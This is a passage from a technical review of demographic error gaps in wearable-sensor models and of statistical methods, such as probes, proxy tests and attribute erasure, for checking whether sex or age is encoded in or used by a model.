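Adversarial debiasing, the remedy aimed most directly at proxies, hardly changed the ratios. The gaps may not have come from proxy use, or the method may have failed to remove the information about sex and age. The researchers do not report how well sex or age could still be predicted from the representation afterwards.

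### Gestures and muscle signals

The clearest gap between men and women comes from a much larger study, *Big data in myoelectric control* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used an armband with eight electrodes that measure the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. They trained a neural network on 306 people to recognise six gestures, such as opening the hand, and tested it on 306 others. It was right 93.0% of the time overall, but significantly more often for men than for women. It was also less accurate for left-handed people than for right-handed people, and that gap was wider. The researchers compared one accuracy figure per person, so repeated trials did not exaggerate the certainty of the result.

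Eddy and colleagues blame the training data, which were 66% male and 96% right-handed. They did not test this by training a model on balanced data, and Lim and D'Souza found a gap even when the data were balanced. Anatomy may contribute, because fat under the skin weakens the signal and an armband's fixed spacing places the electrodes over slightly different muscles in different people.

Adjusting the network's final layers with a few examples from each new user closed the accuracy gap between men and women after about eight repetitions of each gesture. This calibration did not require information about anyone's sex. The gap for left-handed people narrowed but did not close. Calibration also raised the lowest individual accuracy from 43.9% to 59.5% after one repetition and to 78.6% after ten.

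Smaller studies of muscle signals show that results from a few participants can mislead. In *Systematic Evaluation of sEMG Processing Pipelines for Gesture Recognition*, the three people with the lowest accuracy were women, but so was the person with the highest. *FatigueFormer* (2026) describes a model that estimates muscle fatigue, tested on 15 men and 15 women. When they pushed at 20% of their maximum strength, the F1 score on unseen people was 61% for men and 49% for women. At 60%, it was 53% for men and 62% for women. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A report on only the 20% condition could have suggested a bias against women, and one on only the 60% condition a bias against men.

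### Walking that a wristband misses

Step counters and activity trackers have to recognise walking before they can measure it. Straczkiewicz, Huang and Onnela (2023), in *A “one-size-fits-most” walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers*, built a detector from a few fixed rules. To count as walking, acceleration at the wrist must vary by at least 0.3 g (0.3 times the acceleration due to gravity), at a rhythm of 1.4 to 2.3 steps a second, for at least six seconds. The researchers set these limits using data from 1,240 people, whose average age was about 29 in the data that recorded age. The detector recognised 92% of normal walking from wrist data.

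Ray, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids*, tried the same rules on 17 residents of retirement communities, aged 70 or over. The detector found 11% of their walking overall. It found 22% of the walking by people who walked unaided, 4% by those with a cane and 1% by those who used a rollator (a wheeled frame) or a walker. The rules exclude softer and slower steps, which are more common among older people, without estimating anyone's age. Holding a frame also stops the arm from swinging.

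When Ray and colleagues lowered the acceleration limit to 0.1 g and relaxed most of the other rules, the detector found 73% of the walking. But the share of other activity, such as brushing teeth and washing hands, that it correctly ignored fell from 99% to 75%. If someone walked for an hour and spent another hour on such activities, the original rules would record about 7 minutes of walking and the new ones about 59. The new total is nearly right only because 15 minutes of false walking almost make up for the 16 minutes missed.

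The study had no younger group wearing the same watch to compare with these 17 people, so it cannot show how much of the failure is due to age. Slow walking can have a similar effect even in young adults. In Straczkiewicz and colleagues' data, the wrist detector found 91% of treadmill walking at 3 miles an hour but only 5% at 2 miles an hour among walkers aged 18 to 30. The researchers suspect that people held the rail at the slower speed.

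*A catalog of validity indices for step counting wearable technologies* allows a more direct comparison because adults of all ages walked on a treadmill at set speeds. Across all speeds, step counts were off by an average of 30% for older adults and 23% for young adults. The error was 8% for both groups at normal speeds, but at slow speeds it rose to 43% for older adults and 37% for young adults. Slow walking increased the error far more than age did. An older person who walks slowly still gets a worse count, but correcting for speed would probably help more people than correcting for age.

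### When the data differ as well as the people

The largest age gaps come from comparisons between datasets. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained six neural networks to recognise lying, sitting, standing, walking and running from a wrist sensor. The networks' F1 scores, averaged over the five activities, were 24 to 45 percentage points lower for 13 older adults than for 14 younger ones. For walking, the network with the smallest overall gap had an F1 score of 64% for the older group and 97% for the younger.

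The researchers trained and tested the networks separately within each group, so the older group was not missing from the training data. But the younger people performed set activities for researchers, while the older people wore a watch for a week of ordinary life, when their walking included shopping and walking the dog. The younger dataset contained one person aged 62, whose scores averaged 21 points higher than those of the older group but broadly followed the same pattern. This suggests that both age and setting matter, although one person is too few to tell how much each contributes.

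One gap between the older and younger groups narrowed from 41 points to 12 when the model started from a network trained on the UK Biobank, which covers people aged 45 to 79. The older group's score rose from 34% to 70%, and the younger group's also improved. Khayami and colleagues credit the Biobank's wide age range. But its recordings also come from daily life, so the network may have learned to handle everyday movement rather than older people's movement specifically.

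The F1 score itself can create a gap. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, the formula is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a detector finds 90% of a person's active minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the person is active 30% of the time, F1 is 0.89. If the person is active 5% of the time, F1 falls to 0.63 because false alarms outnumber correct detections. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, and its accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94.8%.

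This may explain part of a result in *Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity*, a review of 40 studies. The average F1 score was 85.8% in studies of adults under 60 and 72.3% in studies of people aged 60 or over, while accuracy was nearly the same at 91.7% and 89.9%. The averages for the two age groups also come from different studies, with different devices and activities.

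The gap can disappear when everyone wears the same device in the same setting. *ActiNet* (2025) describes a model that classifies activity intensity from a wrist sensor and reports no noticeable difference in performance by age or sex. The test used CAPTURE-24, a dataset of 151 people in daily life. Its oldest age group starts at 53, so the result may not hold for people in their seventies or eighties.

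### How rarely researchers compare groups

Most studies of wearable devices do not report error gaps between groups. In *(Un)fair devices*, Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed a leading journal on mobile and wearable computing, and they have since extended the review to cover 2018 to 2025. They searched for terms related to devices, machine learning and fairness and found 957 papers, only 89 of which compared performance between groups of people. Those 89 papers were about 5% of everything the journal published in those years. In five other journals and conferences, they found 12 such papers among 514 published in 2022.

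Three-quarters of the 89 papers reported no attempt to reduce bias, whether or not they had found any. The samples were also often too narrow to compare groups well. Among papers that reported gender, the average study had 395 participants, 31% of them women. Fewer than 40% of the papers reported age, and the average participant in those was 34. The published comparisons may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who expect a difference have more reason to look for one. The 89 papers therefore cannot show what share of all devices have an error gap.

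*A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026) describes a model for estimating blood pressure. Although the original records included each patient's sex, the researchers left it out of the inputs, did not use it to balance the training and test data, and did not evaluate the model separately for men and women. They warn readers not to take the overall results as evidence that the model works equally well for both.

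*OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that use data from wearable devices, compares methods separately for men, women, people under 40 and people 40 or over. On its prediction tasks, which cover 1,762 people, the same model ranked first in all four groups. But the benchmark measures each model against a simple reference method within the same group, so a model could rank first for both men and women and still make larger errors for one of them.

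## How can one test whether the inputs contain the attribute?

A developer can train a classifier to predict the attribute from all of the model's inputs, then test it on people who were not in the training data. If it does clearly better than guessing, the inputs contain the attribute. Simpler tests that examine one feature at a time can find obvious proxies such as height, but they cannot show that movement data lacks the attribute, because many weak cues can combine to reveal it. All of these tests require the true sex or age of at least a sample of people, so a developer who never collects this information cannot run them.

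### Correlation, effect size and mutual information

The quickest test of a single feature is its correlation with sex, coded as 0 and 1. For groups of equal size, the correlation r follows from the effect size d, the distance between the group averages in standard deviations:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Height among the American students described earlier has a d of about 2.8, which gives a correlation of 0.82. The inward angle of the thigh has a d of 1.43 in the small healthy sample, which gives a correlation of 0.58.

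Both measures compare averages, so they miss any difference that leaves the averages equal. Suppose every man in a study turns his pelvis through 10 degrees, while half the women turn it through 6 degrees and half through 14. Correlation and effect size are both zero, even though a model could identify everyone's sex from the angle.

Mutual information detects such patterns. It measures how much knowing the feature X reduces uncertainty about the attribute A, by summing over every combination of their values:

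I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) × log [P(x, a) / (P(x) × P(a))]

The result is 0 if X and A are independent. If X determines A completely, as in the pelvis example, it reaches 0.69 with natural logarithms and two groups of equal size.

But mutual information is an average over everyone, so it can hide a feature that reveals the sex of only some people. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, calculated it for six features of the Adult census data. Relationship type had the highest score for sex, but this was only 0.271, where complete dependence would give about 0.64, even though virtually everyone in the category "husband" is male and virtually everyone in "wife" is female. They therefore recommend also counting how often each pair of values occurs together. Small counts can also mislead. For example, everyone from Laos in the data belongs to the category "Asian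 or Pacific Islander", but there are only 23 of them.

### Looking for revealing pockets

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, turned this kind of inspection into a formal procedure, the distributional proxy test. The tester divides a feature's values into regions, for example ten with equal numbers of people, and finds the share of each region who belong to the group in question. The feature counts as a proxy if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

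T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole dataset, and B is the strength of evidence that the tester requires. With B = 19, values in the region must be at least 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. For a group that makes up half the data, the threshold is

T = 19 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 19 × 0.5) = 9.5 / 10 = 0.95

For a group that makes up 3% of the data, it is

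T = 19 × 0.03 / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 = 0.37

A fixed threshold of 0.95 would be much harder to reach for the small group, which would need evidence with a strength of about 614.

Sharma compared the test with older measures on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the group. The table shows three features, each built so that about 83% of the people in its most revealing region were group members.

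| Feature | Largest share found | AUROC | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the value | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.204 |
| Members cluster in one tenth of the range | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| Rare yes-or-no value, 1% of people | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.009 |

Only the largest share stays similar in all three rows. The comparison makes the AUROC look somewhat worse than it could, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of each numeric feature. A flexible classifier would detect the cluster in the second row and reach about 0.70, but it would still score only about 0.52 on the rare value.

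A real example comes from the Adult data, where 94% of the 242 private household servants were women. The test flagged this, although the mutual information between this occupation and sex was only 0.004.

Small regions produce false alarms. Lim and D'Souza's 22 participants would give about two people per region, and two people drawn at random from 11 women and 11 men are both women 24% of the time. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a lower confidence bound on the share instead of the share itself. Guessed labels cause the opposite error, so the test misses regions it should flag. If a method of guessing sex assigns an average probability of being female of 0.9 to women and 0.1 to men, a region that is 95% female appears to be 86% female and falls below the threshold.

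The choice of B is a matter of judgement. Sharma used 19 in most examples but 3 in another, which would lower the threshold for equal groups from 0.95 to 0.75. Other researchers have not yet shown which values of B work well for sensor data. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which has patents pending on the method.

### Why movement data defeat single-feature tests

In the earlier example, women and men differed by 0.8 standard deviations on nine independent features. If women have the higher values, they make up about 81% of the highest tenth of each feature. This is below the threshold of 0.95, so all nine features pass Sharma's test. But the AUROC for their sum is about 0.955, and women make up 99.7% of its highest tenth.

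A lower threshold would catch these nine but miss weaker ones. With B = 3, sixteen independent features that each differ by 0.5 standard deviations between women and men would all pass, because only 71% of the people in the highest tenth of each feature are women. Together, the sixteen would still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.92. Sharma acknowledges that features can pass individually and still reveal the group when combined.

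Software can also search for combinations of input values that reveal the attribute. *Mining for Proxies in Machine Learning Systems*, a blog post by Arthur, a company that sells bias-detection tools, describes a search of the Adult data for rules of the form "if these values occur, the person is male". Married people in repair jobs made up 8% of the records, and 99% of them were men. This works for a few categories, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Nine movement features divided into ten regions each give 84,000 combinations of three, and Rahman and colleagues' network receives 9,216 numbers per gait cycle. A single acceleration reading also means little without the readings before and after it.

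### Predicting the attribute from all inputs

A classifier avoids this search because it learns which combinations matter. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed predicting the attribute from all the remaining data and measuring the result by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups. With Â for the predicted attribute, it is

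BER = ½ × [P(Â = 1 | A = 0) + P(Â = 0 | A = 1)]

The balanced error rate is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect prediction. Unlike accuracy, it does not improve when a classifier exploits unequal group sizes, because always predicting the larger group also gives 0.5. The AUROC has the same advantage and does not depend on a cut-off. For the nine features above, an AUROC of 0.955 corresponds to a balanced error rate of about 0.12.

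Feldman and colleagues chose this measure because it has a link to the 80% rule. Suppose a model selects 40% of women. It breaks the rule if it selects 50% of men or more. Someone could then use its decisions to guess sex, by calling everyone it selects a man and everyone else a woman. At the 50% limit, this guess is wrong for 40% of the women and 50% of the men, so the balanced error rate is 0.45. In general, with β for the share of women selected, the limit is

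BER = ½ − β / 8

If the best possible classifier has a higher balanced error rate than this, no model that uses the same inputs and selects that share of women can break the rule to their disadvantage.

The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice because nobody knows whether a better classifier exists. A high error rate may mean only that the tester chose a poor classifier. Feldman and colleagues point out that better classifiers make the test more sensitive, so a tester should try at least one as powerful as the model under examination.

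The guarantee also becomes weak when a model selects few people. If it selects 2% of men and 1% of women, it falls far short of the 80% rule, but using its decisions to guess sex gives a balanced error rate of 0.495. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that a classifier can have a balanced error rate of one half and still break the rule. The guarantee concerns only selection rates, so it does not rule out error gaps like those in the load model.

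A low balanced error rate shows that some model could treat the groups differently, but it doesn't show that a particular model does. For age in years, the tester predicts each person's age and compares the average error with the average error from guessing the sample's median age for everyone.

### Probing a representation

A developer who builds on a ready-made model such as Sensori may have only its representations to test, so the classifier has to be a probe, trained on those representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what probes can and cannot show about language models, and the same reasoning applies to sensor models.

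A representation cannot contain more information about sex than the recording it comes from, so if a probe can predict sex from the representation, the recording must contain that information too. A failed probe does not rule this out, because the model may have discarded the information or the probe may have been too simple to detect it.

A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can use combinations of the numbers that a linear probe misses. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a linear probe's failure shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover the attribute at that point in the model. A more flexible probe may find it. But a flexible probe can also memorise its training data, so its success may reflect that capacity more than what the representation contains.

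Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and called the difference selectivity:

Selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

In experiments on language, linear probes were the most selective, but non-linear probes were more accurate at recovering complex sentence structure. It makes sense for a proxy audit to report results from both kinds of probe, since a later model that uses the representation may also be non-linear.

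With gait data, the tester must give each person one random label for all their steps. Suppose the tester has wrongly split the data by steps, and a probe scores 90% only by recognising people, as in the earlier example. The probe can memorise each person's random label just as easily and again scores 90%, so selectivity is zero, which exposes the mistake. If every step received its own random label, the probe would score 50%, and the resulting selectivity of 40 points would look reassuring. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a comparable control for models of symbol sequences, in which the researchers moved labels between whole sequences.

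Belinkov lists other comparisons that help interpret a probe's result. One is a probe of the same network with random weights, because even an untrained network retains a good deal of information from its inputs. Another is a model trained directly on the original data to predict the attribute, which shows how much information about the attribute the representation has lost.

### A protocol for gait data

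The steps below combine these tests for a dataset like Lim and D'Souza's.

1. Use exactly the inputs that the load model receives, after the same processing. If the model uses changes from each person's unloaded walk, test those changes and not the raw recordings.
2. Use a subject-wise split. Choose features, fill gaps and set scales using the training people only. Wang and colleagues did this for Sensori and tuned their probes on a fifth of the training set.
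3. Train a linear classifier and a more flexible one. Give errors on the smaller group more weight, so that neither classifier can succeed by favouring the larger group.
4. Report the AUROC and the balanced error rate beside the result of always naming the larger group. Add a classifier that receives only simple summaries, such as the average and standard deviation of each channel.
5. Shuffle the sex labels between people and repeat the whole procedure, many times. With 22 people and no real information, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a single shuffle proves little. If the average is clearly above 50%, look for people who appear in both sets.
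6. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling people. Draw as many people from the test set as it contains, allowing repeats, keep all of each person's steps, and recalculate the result. Wang and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times.
7. Repeat the test with height and walking speed held fixed.

Resampling steps instead of people makes a small study look far too precise. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 80% of the 4,046 gait cycles from Rahman and colleagues' 22 participants. The 95% margin of error would be about 1 percentage point if every cycle counted as an independent case, but about 17 points if each person counted once. Reducing the 17-point margin to 5 points would take roughly 250 people.

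Step 7 shows what kind of proxy the data contain. Researchers can hold speed fixed by setting the treadmill for each person with the Froude formula, as Bruening and colleagues did. They can hold height fixed by calculating the AUROC only from pairs of a woman and a man of nearly the same height, but this needs a large sample. Bruening and colleagues' 24 women and 24 men form 576 possible pairs, but given the average heights and standard deviations, only about 16 pairs would differ by less than 2 centimetres. With a smaller sample, a tester can compare a classifier that receives only height and speed with one that also receives the movement data.

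The original data reveal just as much about sex even if the AUROC drops in step 7. If it fell from 0.85 to 0.65, most of the information about sex would come from size and speed. Workers in a warehouse differ in both, so a model used there could still use all of that information. The original AUROC also applies only to people like those in the sample, so the whole test needs repeating when a model is used on a different workforce.

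### Locating the proxy

Once a classifier can predict sex, the next task is to find out which measurements it relies on. The simplest method is permutation importance. The tester shuffles one feature's values among the test recordings, which breaks its connection with sex, and measures how much worse the classifier becomes:

Importance of feature j = score with the real data − score after shuffling feature j

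For neural networks that read raw recordings, researchers often use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, in proportion to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the inputs. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier units, those units get 7.5 and 2.5. In its basic form the rule is

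Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and R is relevance.

Swami (2024), in *A Framework For Gait-Based User Demography Estimation Using Inertial Sensors*, applied two variants of relevance propagation to a network that predicts sex from one second of walking. The data came from 744 people who wore a sensor at the back of the pelvis, and the network's balanced error rate was about 0.24. Both variants ranked acceleration along the sensor's X axis as most relevant, which Swami interprets as the side-to-side tilt of the pelvis. This agrees with Bruening and colleagues, who found more of this movement in women. Acceleration along the Z axis came second, which Swami connects with women's slower average walking speed. If that is right, the network would predict sex less accurately among people walking at the same speed.

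The result is suggestive at best. A third method, based on how sharply the output changes with each input, ranked a rotation channel first. Among men alone, one variant of relevance propagation ranked the two acceleration channels almost equally, and the other ranked the Z axis higher. Swami also does not report splitting the data by person. The test set held 851 recordings, more than the number of people, so some people must have contributed several. If their other recordings were in the training set, the network may partly have recognised individuals, and the ranking would describe what distinguishes those people.

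### Why correlated features make rankings unstable

Movement channels carry overlapping information, which distorts permutation importance in two opposite ways. One is masking, in which a feature looks unimportant because others carry the same information. Suppose the thigh angle, which has an AUROC of 0.84, appears in a dataset several times under different names, and a classifier averages the copies. The table shows approximately how far the AUROC falls when the tester shuffles one copy.

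| Copies of the feature | AUROC before | AUROC after shuffling one copy | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.002 |

With ten copies, each feature looks harmless, though together they reveal as much about sex as before. A developer who deleted features one by one based on these scores would conclude that no proxy exists.

Shuffling can also overstate a feature's importance. Walking speed equals step length multiplied by step rate, so shuffling step length alone can produce a record of someone who takes two 0.9-metre steps a second but walks at 1 metre per second. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes the same problem in telescope data. A classifier isn't trained on such combinations, and its poor performance on them can inflate the feature's score. In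 simulations reported in *TRIP* (2025), permutation scores considerably overstated the importance of correlated features but not of independent ones.

Other importance scores have similar problems. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports a simulation that averaged a random forest's built-in importance score over 1,000 runs. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, features that had no effect on the outcome ranked highest.

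Shuffling a feature only among people with similar values of the related features avoids creating impossible records. But according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), it can substantially understate importance, because the feature varies little among such people. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) instead proposes scoring a feature after removing those correlated with it, so that they cannot substitute for it.

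For gait data, a practical version is to remove related channels as a group. The tester removes all the pelvic measurements, retrains the classifier and records how far the AUROC falls, then does the same for the torso and the legs. Repeating this with resampled people shows whether removing the same group always causes the largest fall. If the AUROC barely falls whichever group is removed, the information about sex is spread across the body, and deleting a few features will not remove it.

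### A left-right bias in a gait dataset

Attribution can also reveal flaws in the data. Sadeghsalehi (2025), in *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis*, trained networks to recognise diseases from sensors on the head, lower back and both feet. Each network had an attention mechanism that gave every sensor a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and combined the signals accordingly. The table shows the average weights over the test recordings.

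| Task | Head | Lower back | Left foot | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 32.9% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 52.5% |
| Hip osteoarthritis or healthy | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Stroke or healthy | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Parkinson's disease or stroke | 51.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 1.5% |

Doctors compare both legs when they assess arthritis or the effects of a stroke, so it was odd that the networks barely used data from the left foot. Sadeghsalehi checked the published description of the patients and found that all 15 people with osteoarthritis in only one hip had it on the right. A network trained on these data could learn to detect an abnormal right foot and might miss the same disease on the left.

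The explanation is less convincing for stroke. Sadeghsalehi cites a count of 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous as evidence that nearly all the patients had right-sided symptoms. But "ambidextrous" describes hand preference, so the count may record which hand the patients preferred rather than the side of the stroke.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a network's decisions. Sadeghsalehi argues that averaging over many recordings removes the instability seen in single cases. But averaging cannot remove a bias toward one foot that the whole network acquired by chance in training. The two feet carry similar information, so a network that needs only one may come to rely on either. The osteoarthritis test set also contained only two patients. A stronger check would be to swap the left and right recordings for everyone and retrain the network several times. If the bias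 lies in the data, the weight should move to the left foot each time.

Such flaws could create a proxy for sex that exists in only one dataset. The recordings in this dataset came from two makes of sensor. If one make had recorded mostly women and the other mostly men, a classifier could predict sex by recognising the device. Testing the classifier separately on each make's recordings would show whether it was relying on the device.

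## How can one test whether the model uses that information?

A tester can remove or alter the information about sex or age and check whether the model's outputs change. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information, because a representation can contain information about sex that does not affect the prediction. Testers can make the change in the inputs, the model's internal calculations or the representation. Each test measures a different kind of use, so the results can differ for the same model. The most developed experiments use chest X-rays, which pose a similar problem because the image reveals sex even when sex is not a separate input.

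### Why a successful probe does not show use

Suppose a load model condenses each walk into two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and adds them to estimate the load in kilograms. The last column shows a second model that weights the same two numbers differently.

| Walker | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | 1.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 10 kg | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Man, 10 kg | 4 | 6 | −2 | 10 | 9.6 |
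| Woman, 20 kg | 11 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 20.4 |
| Man, 20 kg | 9 | 11 | −2 | 20 | 19.6 |

A probe that subtracts h₂ from h₁ identifies everyone's sex. The first model does not use this difference and gives men and women with the same load the same estimate. The second model adds 0.4 kilograms to the estimate for women and subtracts 0.4 kilograms for men. The probe gives the same result for both models because their representations are identical.

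In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the same argument with coloured shapes and then demonstrate it on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it and trained probes to predict race from its representation. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80 for the three racial groups, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. For sex, the AUROC exceeded 0.90 with both the disease network and the photograph network.

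The photograph network had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to use race or sex in diagnosis. A high probe score may therefore mean only that the information remains after almost any processing of the image. A low score is more informative if the probe is at least as flexible as the part of the model that makes the prediction.

### Obscuring the attribute in the inputs

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, test a model from the outside. They change the other features until none of them, taken singly, reveals the attribute, and then run the unchanged model on the altered data:

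Indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the obscured data

For a numerical feature and two groups, the method finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the midpoint of the two groups' values at that rank. Among Bruening and colleagues' students, for example, a woman taller than 90% of the women would be about 171.7 centimetres tall, and a man taller than 90% of the men about 188.1. Both would be recorded as 179.9 centimetres. The recorded heights then have the same distribution in both sexes but still distinguish tall people from short people within each sex.

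Adler and colleagues checked the method on artificial data in which feature B was always twice feature A. The decision tree they tested used only A. Shuffling B left the tree's accuracy at 100%, but obscuring B lowered it to 53%, because this also removed the information about B from A. On the Adult census data, shuffling the sex column changed almost none of another decision tree's predictions, while obscuring sex in all the other columns changed 13% of them.

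The method's main weakness is that it treats one feature at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all of the attribute's influence. If two features reveal sex only in combination, each has the same distribution in men and women, and the method would leave both unchanged. This is a serious limitation for gait recordings, where much of the information may lie in how the channels vary together. *Disentangling Influence* describes a related audit that first learns a representation that separates the attribute from the rest of the data.

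Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of influence. In the earlier sway example, obscuring sex would give men and women the same readings, 7.5% for the 10-kilogram load and 15% for the 20-kilogram one. The model, which multiplies the reading by 1.2, would then estimate 9 and 18 kilograms. The average error would fall from 4.5 kilograms to 1.5, so the measured influence would be negative even though every estimate had changed. Adler and colleagues' alternative measure avoids this by comparing the new predictions with the model's original ones rather than with the true values.

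Obscuring can also remove information that is necessary for the model's task. If men in a warehouse carry heavier boxes than women, making the two groups' movement data match removes part of the evidence about the load. Accuracy would then fall even if the model did not use sex.

### Looking for proxies inside the model

A model can use a proxy for a protected trait and still produce equal outcomes across groups. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, simplified here, in which a bank serves equal numbers of people in white and black neighbourhoods, and half of each group want a loan. The bank offers loans to the white residents who want one and to the black residents who do not. Half of each group receives an offer, so statistical parity holds, but no black resident who wants a loan can get one.

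Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the model. They split its calculation into a component C, such as "lives in a white neighbourhood", and everything that happens afterwards. The component counts as proxy use if it passes a threshold on each of two measures:

Association = I(C; A) / H(C, A)

Influence = P(the output changes when C takes the value of another, randomly chosen person)

Here I is mutual information and H(C, A) is the uncertainty about C and A together. Association is 0 if C and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the bank example, the association is 1. The influence in that example is 0.5, because a randomly chosen person comes from the other kind of neighbourhood half the time, and the decision then flips.

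The association between a component of the model and the attribute has to hold in both directions, so that each predicts the other. With enough features, the inputs taken together will predict almost any attribute, so nearly every model would fail a one-way test. The two-way measure is meant to find a component that contains the attribute and little else.

Datta and colleagues deleted gender from the Adult data and trained a decision tree on the rest. The tree split first on relationship type, which was both influential and strongly associated with gender. The researchers also examined the rule New Haven used to decide which of 118 firefighters could be promoted. The rule's overall output had an association with race of 0.044, while the parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The differences are small, but testing only the final output would have missed them.

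This method requires access to the model's code, and two programs that always give the same answers can receive different verdicts if their code is written differently. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once, because a proxy's effect can cancel out when functions are combined. Their software handles decision trees and linear models but not deep networks. It can also miss many weak proxies scattered through a model, and sex may well appear in movement data in this form.

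Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve part of this problem for models that predict a weighted sum, β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A component can include any fraction of each term:

C = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

Association is now the squared correlation between C and the attribute, and influence is the variance of C divided by the variance of the predictions. An optimisation program searches all the possible fractions, which took less than a second on the data tested.

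They trained one model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The strongest association between any single input and race was 0.73. A combination of 58 inputs had an association with race of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. In their imitation of a Chicago police model that scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting, no component with an association with race of 0.05 or more had an influence above 0.01.

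The method can also flag a model whose predictions do not depend on the attribute. In the first load model above, the term h₁ has an association with sex of 0.14 and an influence of 0.29. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, so h₁ counts as a proxy even though h₂ cancels its effect exactly. The crime model contained a similar component, whose variance was 14.5 times that of the final predictions because other terms cancelled most of it. Such a warning is useful when a bank hides discrimination behind equal outcomes, but in a gait model the cancelling term may only be correcting for body build.

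### Erasing the attribute from a representation

A tester can erase the attribute from a neural network's representation and measure the predictions again. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients and six ready-made networks. They predicted each number in the representation from the attribute and subtracted the prediction, which for sex roughly means removing the difference between the male and female averages. They then trained a new classifier on what was left and recorded how much AUROC fell for detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The table gives averages over the networks and findings.

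| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | AUROC lost after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of 24 attributes to predict, but erasing it made almost no difference. Erasing heart failure, which was harder to predict, made the most difference. The loss from erasing an attribute depended mainly on how strongly that attribute was associated with the finding, which explained about half of the variation. How strongly the attribute was encoded explained less than one additional percentage point. This fits the earlier explanation of why models use proxies.

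Kim and colleagues also measured how much the classifier's AUROC differed between racial groups. Before erasure, the gap between the groups with the best and worst results averaged 0.071. Erasing race left it at 0.070. Erasing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079, because the classifier lost useful information unevenly across groups. The gap may come from differences in how findings appear or how common they are in each group, and partly from chance, since estimates for the smaller groups are less precise.

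The method removes only the part of the attribute that a weighted sum can recover. After this removal, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five attributes with a non-linear method, sex and race again mattered least, but their effect was not quite zero.

Another weakness is that training a new classifier shows whether the task needs the attribute, not whether the original classifier used it. For example, the second load model separates heavy loads from light ones perfectly both before and after sex is erased, so the AUROC loss is zero. But with the original weights, erasing sex lowers women's estimates by 0.4 kilograms and raises men's by 0.4. A tester should therefore also keep the original classifier and compare its predictions for each person before and after erasure.

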